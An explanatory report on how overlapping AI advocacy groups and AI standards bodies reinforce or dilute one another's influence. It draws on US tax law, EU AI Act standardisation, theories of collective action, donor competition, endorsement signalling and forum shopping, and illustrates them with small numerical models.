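# How overlapping AI advocacy groups and standards bodies affect one another's influence

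## The organisations, and what overlap and influence mean

An AI advocacy group tries to change public policy on artificial intelligence by lobbying, publishing proposals, campaigning or mobilising the public. A standards body writes agreed technical or management requirements, such as which records a company should keep about the risks of an AI system it sells. Work on AI standards began before 2020, and many new advocacy groups formed after ChatGPT was released in late 2022. Both fields now have so many organisations that several often work on the same question, brief the same officials or apply to the same donors. Together they may sometimes advance a proposal further than any one of them could alone, but they may also split money and attention or give officials contradictory advice. Telling these cases apart requires knowing who the organisations are and what "overlap" and "influence"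 could mean for them.

### Advocacy groups and their legal forms

AI advocates want different things, and some want less regulation. In *The AI factions*, Gage (2026) counts six factions in American AI politics. One, which she labels AI Safety, wants binding rules for the leading developers. Another, the Tech Right, wants preemption, meaning a single federal law that would displace state laws on the same subject. Preemption matters to advocates because a group that has won a strong law in one state can lose it to a weaker federal one.

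The groups differ in method as much as in belief. Research institutes publish analysis and proposals. One of them, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), began publishing in 2023 and works on risks from the most advanced systems. Lobbying groups such as Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) press legislators on particular bills. PauseAI US, a public campaign, recruits volunteers to demand a halt to the development of the most powerful AI. Election spenders such as the Leading the Future network try to change who holds office. In practice, these categories overlap. Matsakis (2023) reported in *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* that the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, then about two months old and doing research and polling, had already met two dozen lawmakers and planned to move into formal lobbying.

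US law makes sharper distinctions. A research institute is typically a charity under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code. Its donors can deduct their gifts from taxable income, and in return it must stay out of election campaigns and keep lobbying from becoming a substantial part of its work. Chung (2025), in *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)*, describes an optional test that defines "substantial" numerically. A charity that chooses it can lobby without paying a penalty tax if it spends no more on lobbying than 20% of its first $500,000 of annual expenditure, plus 15% of the next $500,000, 10% of the $500,000 after that and 5% of the remainder, up to a ceiling of $1 million. A charity that spends $2 million a year can put $250,000 into lobbying, and one that spends $17 million reaches the ceiling. By one estimate that Chung cites, under 2% of charities choose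 this test. For the rest, the IRS, the federal tax agency, weighs staff time and money case by case.

These rules define lobbying narrowly, as attempts to influence legislation. Nonpartisan research does not count, nor does contact with a government agency about something other than a bill. A charity can therefore comment on an agency's technical guidance, or send staff to a standards committee, without using any of its lobbying allowance. This gives charities a reason to favour such work, apart from its merits.

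A social welfare organisation under section 501(c)(4) has far more freedom to engage in politics. According to the IRS, lobbying can be its primary activity, and it may take some part in election politics as long as that is not its primary activity. It reports its large donors to the tax authorities, but the public generally does not learn their names. A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums to elect or defeat candidates, but may not give money to candidates or parties. The Congressional Research Service's *Super PACs in Federal Elections* notes that super PACs must report their donors, but the original source of the money can stay hidden, for example when donors give to a 501(c)(4) that then gives to the super PAC. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* criticises Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) that favours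 AI regulation, for keeping the source of money hidden in this way.

A single team often runs several organisations because each legal form permits something that another forbids. Public First Action has ties to three PACs (one for Republicans, one for Democrats, one bipartisan), according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Its opponent, Leading the Future, is a super PAC with two affiliated PACs and a linked 501(c)(4), according to Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* (2026). These eight legal entities represent only two strategies, so measuring overlap by counting organisations will overstate it.

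### Standards bodies and the force of a standard

The busiest international venue for AI standards is SC 42, a subcommittee that ISO (the International Organization for Standardization) runs jointly with IEC (the International Electrotechnical Commission). Fort (2024) explains in *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* that both are private organisations in which national delegations have equal votes. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is part of the United Nations. Fort reports that critics call the ITU's procedures lax and open to politically motivated proposals, and that some major American companies have dropped out.

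The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) is a professional association with its own standards arm, whose participants come disproportionately from the United States. Europe has three recognised standards bodies, CEN, CENELEC and ETSI. CEN and CENELEC run a joint committee on AI. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is a US government agency, and its AI Risk Management Framework covers much of the same material as ISO and IEC's guidance on risk. Companies also form consortia around a single problem, such as the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, which works on ways to show where a digital image or recording came from.

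Standards start out voluntary. Nobody has to follow ISO/IEC 42001, the main international standard on how an organisation manages AI, unless a customer writes it into a contract, a government makes it a condition of purchase, or a law refers to it. The EU has a set procedure for referring to standards in law. The European Commission requests a standard, a European body writes it, and the Commission reviews the result and may cite it in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette. The European Union's *Art. 40 AI Act Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables* gives a company that follows a cited standard a presumption of conformity, meaning authorities presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. A company that doesn't follow the standard has to show in some other way that it meets those requirements.

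Citation by the Commission is the decisive step. Smith, in *Understanding the different types of standards relevant to EU AI Act compliance*, says that the European bodies could in theory adopt a blank document, but that it would carry no presumption of conformity until the Commission cited it. The first AI Act standard to be cited was EN 18286:2026, on quality management. The law firm Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) reported the citation in December 2026.

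### Four kinds of overlap

Organisations overlap when their mandates cover the same question, audience or decision, and they may also share a funder. They can have one of these things in common without the others, and one may increase an organisation's influence while another reduces it.

ISO/IEC 42001 and EN 18286 overlap because both concern how a company manages its AI. In its policy paper *AI governance and standards* (2025), the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC) warns that the Commission's requests can produce requirements that differ slightly from the international ones. The ICC has an interest in this complaint because it represents businesses that would pay to comply twice, but it may still be right.

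Groups that work on different subjects can compete for the same people's attention. A group campaigning on chip exports and another campaigning on chatbots for children may need the same hour of a legislative aide's time. A new group can therefore take a meeting from an older one without disagreeing with it. It can also persuade the aide to take AI seriously for the first time, which helps both groups.

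Groups overlap in policy request when they ask for the same decision, whatever their reasons. Gage describes left-leaning "AI Populists" and right-leaning "MAGA Populists" opposing data centres together. Groups can also share a subject and an audience but face a hard choice over what to request. *The flood*, by Leicht, describes a draft federal bill that offered AI safety rules and a stronger government centre for AI standards in exchange for preempting many state laws. Leicht thought the safety gains were real and the trade at least debatable, but ARI and other prominent safety groups rejected it outright. If half of them had accepted it, legislators could have cited their support against the groups that refused.

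Shared funding has the least predictable effect. In 2023, Matsakis found that one grant-maker, Open Philanthropy, had funded IAPS, the Center for AI Safety and an older think tank, the Center for a New American Security. A common funder can prevent repetition by giving each group a separate task. It can also leave them all short of money at once if it changes its mind, and opponents can portray them as a single group. Groups compete directly for small donors. The discussion *AI policy 501(c)(4) recommendations for individual donors* lists the Secure AI Project, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and PauseAI US as seeking money. Among standards bodies, ISO and IEC earn royalties on the standards they publish, so a free document on the same subject could reduce their income.

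Overlap produces reinforcement when one organisation's activity raises another's influence. It produces dilution when one organisation lowers another's influence, by taking its money or attention or by contradicting it. Duplication concerns the work itself, and occurs when a second organisation repeats what another has done and adds little to the result. It is often a form of dilution, but not always. A redundant report takes no influence from other organisations if its funder would not have paid for anything else in the field, and officials may trust a conclusion more when a second team reaches it independently. Two reports with no content in common can still seriously weaken each other's influence if their recommendations conflict.

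### Three measures of influence

*Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU* (Dür, 2008) adopts a definition of influence as a causal link between what an actor wants and what is decided. Much of the evidence on AI lobbying does not measure that link. For example, *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), a study of public comments to US federal policymakers, found that civil society organisations cited every type of evidence at two to three times the rate of businesses. This finding describes what groups submit, not its effect on decisions. The same study acknowledges that industry has an enormous advantage in the media, in lobbying and in congressional testimony.

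Preference attainment compares what a group asked for with what was decided. Suppose that a bill can range from 0 (no rules) to 100 (a complete ban), that the first draft stands at 40 and that the final law lands on 60. A moderate group that asked for 60 got everything, and a radical group that asked for 100 fell 40 points short. By simple distance the moderates look powerful and the radicals look like failures, even if the radicals did all the work. Dür describes a refinement by the political scientists Schneider and Baltz, which credits movement towards a group's ideal:

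influence = |ideal − starting position| − |ideal − final position|

Now the moderates score |60 − 40| − |60 − 60| = 20, and the radicals score |100 − 40| − |100 − 60| = 20. A third group that wanted 80 and did not lobby also scores 20. The measure shows how much closer the outcome moved to each group's position, but not which group caused the move, and this problem gets worse as more groups share a position. It also arises in practice. *Structural lobbying power* (2026), a survey of interest group leaders in eight European polities, found that larger organisations reported getting more of what they wanted even when they lobbied little. Stated demands may also be bargaining positions. *Reproducibility is not construct validity* (2026), which draws on 857 submissions to the EU's consultations on AI regulation, suggests that business associations may amplify their concerns in public.

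Researchers can instead measure attributed influence by asking the groups themselves, their rivals or expert observers how influential each group is. The answers cover every channel, including private meetings, but they record perceptions, which can be self-serving. Dür notes that in European trade policy, non-governmental organisations complained of their own weakness and the power of business, while business lobbyists complained of the reverse.

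In process-tracing, researchers use drafts, meeting records, interviews and borrowed wording to follow a decision back to its source. This method comes closest to showing a cause, but it fails where records are missing. A researcher who finds no trace of a private conversation may conclude that there was no influence. Overlap also makes influence harder to trace, because when five groups circulate a phrase that later appears in a statute, researchers cannot tell from the wording whose copy the drafter read.

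Dür concludes that tracing tends to underestimate influence, while preference attainment tends to overestimate it. The choice of measure can even reverse a result. Oeri, Rinscheid and Kachi (2021), in *Lobbying Influence*, applied three measures to 312 organisations in Swiss energy policy: influence as each organisation rated its own, influence as others rated it, and preference attainment. Organisations with larger political budgets scored higher on both ratings but lower on preference attainment. The lower score doesn't necessarily mean that spending hurt them, since groups may spend more when they face an unwelcome proposal. A claim that a group "has influence" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which measure was used.

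### The missing counterfactual

No measure shows how the same decision would have gone with fewer organisations present, which is the evidence most needed to judge the effect of overlap. Nor can a researcher remove one group hypothetically and assume the others would have acted the same, because the mobilisation and influence of one group often depend on those of others, as Beyeler points out in *Issue Campaigns, Coalitions, Movements*. Without ARI, its donors might have paid for another lobbying group, its allies might have taken up its bills, and its opponents might have raised less money. A group may also have been influential without any visible result, if all its effort went into preventing a worse law.

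The US midterm elections of November 2026 give a small example. Gage reports that two populist PACs, Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance, opposed six and five candidates respectively in the general election, and that all eleven lost. Senator Jon Husted of Ohio is on both lists, so the eleven defeats are of ten people. Most of the targets were Republicans in a year when Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats, and Gage cautions that the effect of the money is hard to separate from that of the Democratic wave. The tally also does not show whether two PACs achieved more against Husted than one would have.

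### Where advocates and standards bodies meet

Some advocates work inside the standards process. A 2025 document from the Council of the EU names researchers, consumers and NGOs among the participants in the CEN-CENELEC committee on AI, which has a special task group to help them take part. Advocates also meet the standards bodies on the AI Act's Advisory Forum, where CEN, CENELEC and ETSI hold permanent seats. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the forum's members elected an officer of the advocacy group Center for Democracy and Technology Europe as a co-chair in November 2026. The larger connection is through legislation. According to the European Ombudsman, EU product laws of this type have set only essential requirements since 1985 and left the detail to standards, so an advocate who wins a clause in such a law may have won only a general phrase. Such a clause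 may also take effect late. EU legislators postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, and Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) lists the late arrival of harmonised standards among the official reasons. Outsiders have also had trouble following the drafting of standards, and the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) records a formal request to the Commission to make it more transparent.

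## Theory of several advocacy groups working for one cause

Claims about the effect of an extra advocacy group rest partly on theory, because nobody can rerun a vote with fewer groups present. Most of that theory predates AI advocacy. Economists developed it for public goods and charities, political scientists for lobbying in American states, and a sociologist for the civil rights movement. They reached different conclusions, and each argument relies on assumptions that may not hold for AI.

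### Free riding on a shared goal

A law that made AI systems safer would protect both the people who campaigned for it and the people who didn't. Economists call this kind of benefit a public good, because nobody can be shut out of it. *The Logic of Collective Action* (Olson, 1965) concluded that people who share an interest usually won't contribute to pursuing it. One person's contribution barely changes the chance that the law passes, and if it does pass, that person benefits whether or not they contributed. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom recounts that scholars soon called this the "zero contribution thesis". Olson made exceptions for very small groups, and for groups that can use coercion or "some other special device" to make their members act together.

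One such device is a selective incentive, a benefit reserved for contributors, such as market data that a trade association can offer its members. Berkhout (2020) notes in *Population Ecology of Interest Representation* that, in Olson's account, the organisations that overcome free riding typically represent narrow interests. AI policy seems to fit this pattern. A few developers would each bear a large share of a new safety rule's cost, so each has reason to lobby even if the others do nothing. The rule's benefits, however, would be spread thinly across the public.

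Advocacy groups can also free ride on one another. Suppose a lobbying campaign costs $60,000 and four groups want the same law. If each would pay at most $50,000 to get it, none will run the campaign alone, although together they would pay up to $200,000. Two of them could contribute $30,000 each and both come out ahead. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* explains that a willing subgroup has a collective action problem of its own. Its members may also resent the groups that pay nothing. If one group would instead pay $100,000, it will run the campaign and the other three will get the law for free.

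So a fifth group with the same goal may add nothing to the campaign, and may even shrink it if the others wait for the newcomer to pay. This prediction assumes that groups care only about whether the law passes. But groups also need credit to show donors what they achieved, so they may join a campaign that already has plenty of money. Lobbying records could help distinguish the two motives. When an ally spends more on a bill, a group's own spending should fall if groups free ride and rise if they compete for credit. The test works only if the ally's spending changes for a reason unrelated to the bill, such as a grant that ends on a fixed date, because a bill that is about to pass may attract everyone's money at once.

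A donor who cares enough about the outcome can avoid the problem by paying for most of the work. A large grant-maker such as Open Philanthropy could do this. The groups then depend heavily on one donor's judgement about what is worth doing.

### Niches and carrying capacity

Olson also expected interest groups to accumulate in stable societies, because groups that have overcome free riding tend to last. Perhaps they would eventually obstruct the society's institutions. In *The Population Ecology of Interest Representation*, a 1996 book on lobbying in the fifty American states, Gray and Lowery argued that the environment limits the number of groups. They took the idea from biology, where the resources in a habitat limit how many animals can live there.

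According to Berkhout, a group's main goal is to survive, and everything else it does, including lobbying, depends on that. To survive, it needs members who will pay dues and officials who have a reason to grant it access. The supply of both depends on the number of potential supporters and on how active government is in the area. A wave of AI bills therefore makes room for more AI groups, but only up to a maximum number, called the carrying capacity.

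Groups that depend on the same resources share a niche, and they reduce competition by dividing it up. Some environmental groups, for instance, recruit relatively conservative members, while others recruit progressives. This division can arise without planning, because organisations find it hard to change their core goals and activities. Most variety therefore comes from new groups, and the ones that suit their environment survive.

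A new group's effect on existing groups changes as their number grows. At first, the public may not accept that such groups should exist. Berkhout's example is gay rights groups, which were unthinkable before the 1950s and legitimate by the 1970s. During this early stage, each new group can make the next one easier to start. The number of groups then grows quickly until competition for members and money slows the growth. After that, the total stays level while individual groups form and close. The rapid increase in AI groups after ChatGPT looks like the period of fast growth, but fast growth doesn't show how many groups the field can support. A better sign that the field has reached its limit would be older groups closing while new ones still form and public interest holds up.

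Berkhout judges that research has broadly supported these assumptions, and more so than Olson's. The theory explains how many groups exist and of what types, but he describes linking it to access and policy outcomes as the field's current challenge. The gap matters here because Gray and Lowery suggest in *A Niche Theory of Interest Representation* that exclusive members and finances may matter more to a group than exclusive access to officials. Two AI groups could have entirely separate donors and still compete for time with the same senator. Their specialisation would let both survive but add little to their joint influence.

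### An illustrative cost example

An example with invented numbers shows how much a cause's influence depends on whether its groups reach different audiences. Suppose the cause has a budget of 100, split equally among n groups, and each group spends 20 on fixed costs such as a director, an office and accounts. That leaves 100 − 20n in total for advocacy. Suppose also that influence on an audience equals the square root of the money spent on it, so each extra dollar achieves less than the one before.

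If all n groups address the same audience, their spending adds up and total influence is √(100 − 20n). If each group addresses a different audience, it spends (100 − 20n)/n there, and total influence across the n audiences is √(n(100 − 20n)).

| Number of groups | Money left for advocacy | Total influence, one shared audience | Total influence, a different audience each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 8.9 | 8.9 |
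| 2 | 60 | 7.7 | 11.0 |
| 3 | 40 | 6.3 | 11.0 |
| 4 | 20 | 4.5 | 8.9 |

If the groups all address the same audience, each one after the first wastes its fixed cost of 20. Two or three groups do best when each has a different audience, and four do no better than one. The best number is then the budget divided by twice the fixed cost, which is 2.5 here. It would rise to five if the groups shared an office and cut their fixed costs to 10 each.

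Splitting money among several groups can increase their total influence in this model because each group's influence rises with the square root of its spending. If influence rose in direct proportion to spending, one group would always be best, because splitting the money would only add fixed costs. One group would also be best if officials responded only to large campaigns.

The table also assumes that one group can reach only one audience. A single group that divided its 80 evenly between two audiences would score 2√40, or 12.6, which is more than two separate groups would score. So the case for a second organisation depends on some barrier that limits the first. US tax law creates one by keeping charities out of elections, and partisan distrust may create another. Without a barrier, an existing group could hire someone to speak to the new audience and save the cost of a second director.

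Meeting records could show whether two groups brief different officials, but what happens after a group closes would be better evidence. If nobody takes over its contacts, it was probably reaching people the others could not. Such evidence is scarce even for older movements. Olzak and Ryo remark in *Organizational Diversity, Vitality and Outcomes in the Civil Rights Movement* that sociologists often assert that a diversity of organisations helps a movement but rarely test the claim.

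### Competition for donors

The cost example fixes the budget at 100, but groups spend money to raise money. Rose-Ackerman (1982), in *Charitable Giving and "Excessive" Fundraising*, modelled what happens when they compete for it. Her charities stand at different points along a line that she calls ideology, and each donor prefers some point on it. Donors learn that a charity exists only when it sends them a brochure. If a charity writes to a share α of a population of m people, each brochure costs v and the average recipient gives x, its net revenue is

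R = αm(x − v)

The charity sends brochures to its most promising donors first, so the average gift falls as it writes to more people. It stops when one more brochure would bring in no more than it costs. Fundraising then takes v/x of everything the charity receives.

Rivals can raise the share of receipts that a charity spends on fundraising. Suppose that a brochure costs $1 and that gifts fall evenly from $9 for the keenest donor to nothing for the least keen. The charity sends brochures only to donors who would give at least $1, so its average gift is $5 and it spends 20% of its receipts on fundraising. Now suppose that new charities attract so many of its supporters that even the keenest gives only $1.50. With the same $1 cutoff, its average gift falls to $1.25 and it spends 80% of its receipts on fundraising.

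New charities keep forming as long as they can cover their costs. Rose-Ackerman concludes that if anyone can start a charity, the share of donations that the last one to enter spends on fundraising approaches 100%. She compares the problem to a congested road, where each driver considers their own travel time but ignores the delay they cause others.

Donors who avoid wasteful charities do not necessarily prevent this. Rose-Ackerman considers donors who see what share of its money each charity spends on fundraising and dislike high shares. The result can be unstable, because a charity that loses some gifts reports a higher share the next year and then loses more, while a large charity can use its low share to grow further. Too many charities may still enter, unless donors expect newcomers to be especially wasteful. More sophisticated donors also consider where the extra money comes from. They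 approve of fundraising that persuades people to give instead of spending on themselves, but gain little from fundraising that moves gifts between two charities they like equally.

Rose-Ackerman did not think that real charities were close to this limit. Donors are loyal to charities they know, and a limited number of people want to found new ones. These barriers leave more money for services but reduce the variety of charities, a trade-off she called a central policy dilemma. A joint appeal such as the United Way reduces spending on solicitation but may shut out charities with minority views.

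Her pessimism depends on how much of the money a charity raises would otherwise have gone to another. *Goodwill bazaar* (Aldashev and Verdier, 2010) models non-governmental organisations (NGOs) that divide their staff's time between projects and fundraising. If the total pool of donations is fixed, each NGO spends more time on fundraising as the number of NGOs rises. An earlier version, *NGO Competition and the Markets for Development Donations* (Verdier and Aldashev, 2007), found that free entry would then usually produce too many NGOs. The published version finds that there may be too many or too few, depending on how efficient fundraising is.

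If the pool can grow, and NGOs cooperate in attracting new donors, the result reverses. Each NGO spends less time on fundraising as their number rises, and free entry produces too few of them. In a summary for VoxEU, Aldashev explains that an appeal may "awaken" someone who has never given before, and that person may then give to a different NGO. Because NGOs don't take into account the gifts they bring to others, too few NGOs enter. Aldashev also warns that fierce competition can make pocketing donations more tempting for dishonest managers. An NGO that spends most of its time on fundraising has little left for its project, so these managers sacrifice less of the project when they take the money.

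Awakened donors may also explain why groups crowd into the same subject, when niche theory would have them spread out. *Samaritan Bundles*, by Aldashev, Marini and Verdier, assumes that an appeal on one issue informs donors about it and so helps every NGO that works on it. NGOs may then cluster on the issue despite the stiffer competition, and are more likely to when many donors care about several issues and fundraising is efficient. In the model, this clustering is socially wasteful when fundraising costs are intermediate and donors are relatively keen to give. The fact that many AI groups choose the same topic is therefore weak evidence that it deserves so much attention.

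Rose-Ackerman's brochures are more like PauseAI US's appeals to small donors than like an application to a foundation. A foundation can compare competing proposals and decline to fund the same work twice, but applicants still use staff time on proposals that fail. For either kind of donor, a new group's effect depends on where its money would otherwise have gone. In the cost example with one shared audience, a second group raises total influence only if it brings in more new money than the 20 it needs for its own fixed costs. Growth in the field's total income wouldn't show that new groups had brought in that money, because news about AI might have attracted donors anyway. Donor-level records would be better evidence if they showed people making their first AI gift to a new group and later giving to older ones.

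### Independent and correlated endorsements

Several groups that reach the same legislator may still be useful if each group's opinion adds information that the others' opinions don't. In another example with invented numbers, a legislator gives a bill a 30% chance of being good. A group endorses 80% of good bills and 40% of bad ones, and opposes the rest.

The odds that the bill is good start at 30 to 70. Groups are twice as likely to endorse a good bill as a bad one, so each independent endorsement doubles the odds. They oppose 20% of good bills and 60% of bad ones, so each independent decision to oppose the bill divides the odds by three.

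| What the legislator hears | Chance that the bill is good |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% |
| One endorsement | 46% |
| Two independent endorsements | 63% |
| Three independent endorsements | 77% |
| Three endorsements that repeat one funder's judgement | 46% |
| Two endorsements and one opposition, all independent | 36% |

The rise to 77% depends on the groups judging independently, so that for a bill of a given quality, one group's verdict doesn't help predict another's. If all three groups repeat their funder's judgement, their endorsements count as one, and the legislator should stop at 46%. If the legislator thinks it equally likely that the three groups copied their funder or judged for themselves, three endorsements raise the chance only to 55%.

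Legislators may not make this correction. *Navigating the Lobbying Landscape* (Giachini, Ciambezi and colleagues, 2025) models people who treat each message from others as fresh evidence about the world, when it reflects the sender's current opinion. The simulations assume this behaviour and do not test whether legislators share it. If they do, three copied endorsements could take a legislator to 77%, until someone points out the common funder. Opponents therefore have a good reason to publicise shared funding.

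Shared funding does not prove that groups share a judgement. A funder may give its grantees complete freedom, or have chosen them because they already agreed with it. But a funder may also change what a group does. *The Price of Civil Rights* seeks to explain a substantial change in the agenda of the NAACP, the American civil rights organisation, by looking at its biggest funder, the Garland Fund. Separate funding doesn't guarantee independence either, since groups can hire from the same circle and rely on the same reports. A practical test would be to compare how often groups disagree about a bill when they share a funder and when they don't. It would be especially informative if a group opposed a bill that its main funder supported.

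Legislators also learn more from an endorsement when the group is selective. If a group endorses every AI safety bill, they learn nothing about a particular bill from its endorsement. If a group endorses 40% of good bills and 10% of bad ones, its endorsement quadruples the odds that a bill is good, which is the same effect as two ordinary endorsements that each double the odds.

In this example, opposition from a third group lowers the chance more than a third endorsement raises it. After two endorsements, the chance is 63%. A third endorsement raises it to 77%, while opposition cuts it to 36%, lower than after one endorsement alone. Opposition has a large effect because these groups seldom oppose good bills, so the legislator takes it as a serious warning. The drop would be smaller if the groups opposed good bills more often.

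This assumes that legislators use endorsements to judge whether a bill is good. A legislator who cares mainly about re-election may instead see an endorsement as a sign of votes or campaign money. That legislator could give full weight to each of three groups that share a funder but have separate memberships, and might give little weight to three independent think tanks with no members. Researchers could distinguish between these two uses of endorsements by telling some legislative staff that the endorsers share a funder and checking whether those staff give the endorsements less weight than other staff do.

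### The radical flank

A group may also oppose a bill because the bill is too weak. Its opposition might then make the bill, and the moderate groups behind it, look reasonable. Haines's *Radical Flank Effects* describes how the actions of radical groups can improve or damage the reputation and effectiveness of moderate ones, depending on how third parties react. Whether a group counts as radical depends on how legitimate its goals, language and tactics seem to outsiders. ARI may look moderate next to PauseAI US but radical next to a think tank that asks only for more research.

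Radicals may help moderates by making smaller requests seem modest. Officials who fear unrest may make a deal with moderates to avoid it, and donors may fund moderates for the same reason. But outsiders may also blame moderates for what radicals do. The effect therefore depends largely on whether the audience can tell the two apart. Chenoweth and Schock (2017) describe research finding that internal conflict in the Texas women's movement helped moderates by letting them publicly distance themselves from radicals and appeal to political elites.

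This seems to conflict with the signalling example, where one group's opposition cancelled most of the effect of two endorsements, but the two results are consistent if legislators know why a group objects. Suppose a radical group opposes everything short of a complete ban. It will oppose good and bad compromise bills equally often, so a legislator learns nothing about a bill's quality from its opposition, and the chance that the bill is good stays at 63%. The legislator may also infer that the bill is not extreme. If the legislator mistakes the same opposition for an expert's warning, the chance falls to 36%.

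Haines based his argument on the American civil rights movement. *An Imperfect Assessment of Movement Flank Actions* (Morgan, 1990) reviews his book and its main evidence, the outside income of seven organisations between 1952 and 1970. The organisations ranged from the moderate National Urban League to the radical Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee (SNCC). The moderates' income generally rose from 1957, and the movement's total income rose sharply in the 1960s. After 1965, income generally fell for SNCC and for the Congress of Racial Equality, another of the more radical groups. Haines concluded that the radicals had helped the moderates raise money.

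Total income (the pool, in Aldashev and Verdier's terms) grew, which counts against the simplest alternative explanation, that a fixed amount of money moved from radicals to moderates. It is much harder to show that radicals caused the growth. Morgan reports that 46% of the income figures are estimated or missing. The Black Muslims and the Black Panthers, whose growing appeal is part of Haines's explanation, are not among the seven organisations. SNCC was founded only in 1960, so it cannot explain why the moderates' income began to rise in 1957. The timing also does not separate the effect of radical groups from the effects of the moderates' own campaigns or the news coverage of the period.

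Haines also noted that Congress passed the Civil Rights Act of 1964 and the Voting Rights Act of 1965 during a racial crisis, and that these laws met long-standing demands of the NAACP and the Urban League. He interpreted this as officials choosing the moderate option once a radical one existed. His interpretation relies partly on the fear of violence, which makes it a poor guide to AI campaigns. Officials have much less to fear from PauseAI US's demand for a halt, although they can still compare it with a modest bill.

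Experiments can isolate the effect of comparing a moderate group with a radical one by describing the same moderate group to everyone but mentioning the radical group only to some. They cannot easily recreate the position of an official who expects trouble if negotiations with the moderates fail. To study such decisions, researchers would need records of what officials said privately when they chose to deal with the moderates, and some sign that they were considering the radicals.

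## Theory of rival standards bodies, and its tests in other industries

Advocacy groups compete for donors and officials' attention, and standards bodies also compete for applicants. A company that wants its technology made a standard, or its product certified, can often choose the body most likely to decide in its favour, which is known as forum shopping. A strict body may then have to relax its requirements to keep its applicants. Whether this happens depends largely on whom the approval has to convince.

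### Why sponsors avoid the most lenient body

*A Model of Forum Shopping, with Special Reference to Standard Setting Organizations* (Lerner and Tirole, 2006) models the choice of a standards body as a three-stage game. A sponsor, such as a company promoting a technology, first picks a body. The body then studies the proposal and decides whether to endorse it, sometimes after asking for changes. Finally, users decide whether to adopt it. A tough body is more likely to reject the proposal, but its approval counts for more with users. The sponsor therefore wants the most lenient body whose endorsement users will still believe.

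Suppose that half of all proposals are good, and that neither the sponsor nor the users know in advance which ones. Users gain 1 from adopting a good proposal and lose 2 from adopting a bad one. Every body passes all the good proposals, but bodies differ in the share b of bad ones that they let through. If users adopt everything that a body approves out of 100 proposals, their net gain is

(50 × 1) − (50b × 2) = 50 − 100b

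| Share of bad proposals passed (b) | Approvals per 100 proposals | Users' net gain if they adopt | Do users adopt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | Yes |
| 0.1 | 55 | 40 | Yes |
| 0.5 | 75 | 0 | Just |
| 0.8 | 90 | −30 | No |
| 1 | 100 | −50 | No |

The sponsor picks the body with b = 0.5, which gives it a 75% chance of an approval that users will act on. A more lenient body would approve more proposals, but nobody would adopt them. So competition for applicants lowers standards only to the point where users break even, and the sponsor keeps the whole benefit.

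Sponsors with a better record can use more lenient bodies. If 40% of a sponsor's proposals were good, users would adopt an approved standard only if the body passed no more than a third of bad proposals (b ≤ 1/3). At 60%, that limit would rise to three-quarters, and at two-thirds, users would adopt even if the body passed everything. A lenient body may therefore have strong applicants, so its leniency alone is poor evidence that the standards it approves are bad.

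A sponsor can also attract users with a concession, such as a lower royalty on its patents. Suppose it gives up 0.5 on each adoption and users gain the same amount. A good proposal is now worth 1.5 to users and a bad one is worth -1.5, so they will adopt the proposal regardless of what the body decides. A sponsor that earns 3 per adoption would make the concession, because it prefers a certain 2.5 to a 75% chance of 3. A sponsor that earns only 1 would keep its royalty and apply to the stricter body.

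Chiao, Lerner and Tirole (2006), in *The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations*, restate the general model compactly. Let a be the known strength of a proposal, q its hidden quality and c the concession. Let π(c) be the sponsor's profit, which falls as the concession grows. The body learns q and endorses the proposal if

a + q + c + απ(c) ≥ 0

Here α is the weight that the body gives to the sponsor's profit, so a high α means a friendly body. Users see only the endorsement, and they adopt the proposal if the sum of a, c and the average q of endorsed proposals is at least zero. The model predicts that sponsors with strong proposals will choose friendlier bodies and concede less, while sponsors with weak proposals will need a tougher body, a bigger concession or both.

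### What a new body changes

In the example, the effect of a new body depends on which bodies already exist. Suppose the only body passes 10% of bad proposals, and users gain 40. A newcomer that passes 50% of them (b = 0.5) would attract every sponsor, because the chance of approval would rise from 55% to 75%. The users' gain would fall to zero, and the older body could lose all its influence without changing its rules.

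Now suppose the only existing body has b = 0.8, so users ignore it and adopt nothing. The same newcomer would make adoption possible, and a newcomer with b = 0.1 would leave users 40 better off. To distinguish these cases, one would need to know how strict the newcomer is compared with the bodies users already trust, not just how many bodies there are.

Users can also get better terms when a sponsor has a limited choice of standards bodies. Lerner and Tirole find that a sponsor who can't use its preferred body must concede more than it would like.

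The example lets each sponsor apply only once, but real sponsors may try again after a rejection. If a second body also has b = 0.5 and judges independently, a bad proposal has a 75% chance of passing at least one of them. Users who never hear about rejections would then lose 25 per 100 proposals by adopting, so they should stop trusting both bodies. Publishing rejections would solve the problem in this example, because the bodies reject only bad proposals. *Fear of Rejection?* (Farhi, Lerner and Tirole, 2008) covers transparency and certification with several grades.

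### When the law accepts the approval

Users restrain the sponsor only if they can refuse. Suppose a law gives a company the same legal protection whichever body approves its product. A sponsor that wants only that protection no longer has to convince anyone, so it picks b = 1, and the people who must live with the results lose 50 per 100 proposals.

Few governments would write the law so loosely. The EU gives a presumption of conformity only to standards that the European Commission has requested and cited. California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, offered AI developers a liability shield for meeting a private body's standards but still required the state's attorney general to license the body, according to The Dispatch. Licensing sets a minimum strictness. If the state licensed only bodies with b of 0.2 or less, sponsors would all choose 0.2 and users would gain 30. Ten licensed bodies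 would then serve users as well as one, as long as the state could tell how strict each body was and kept checking.

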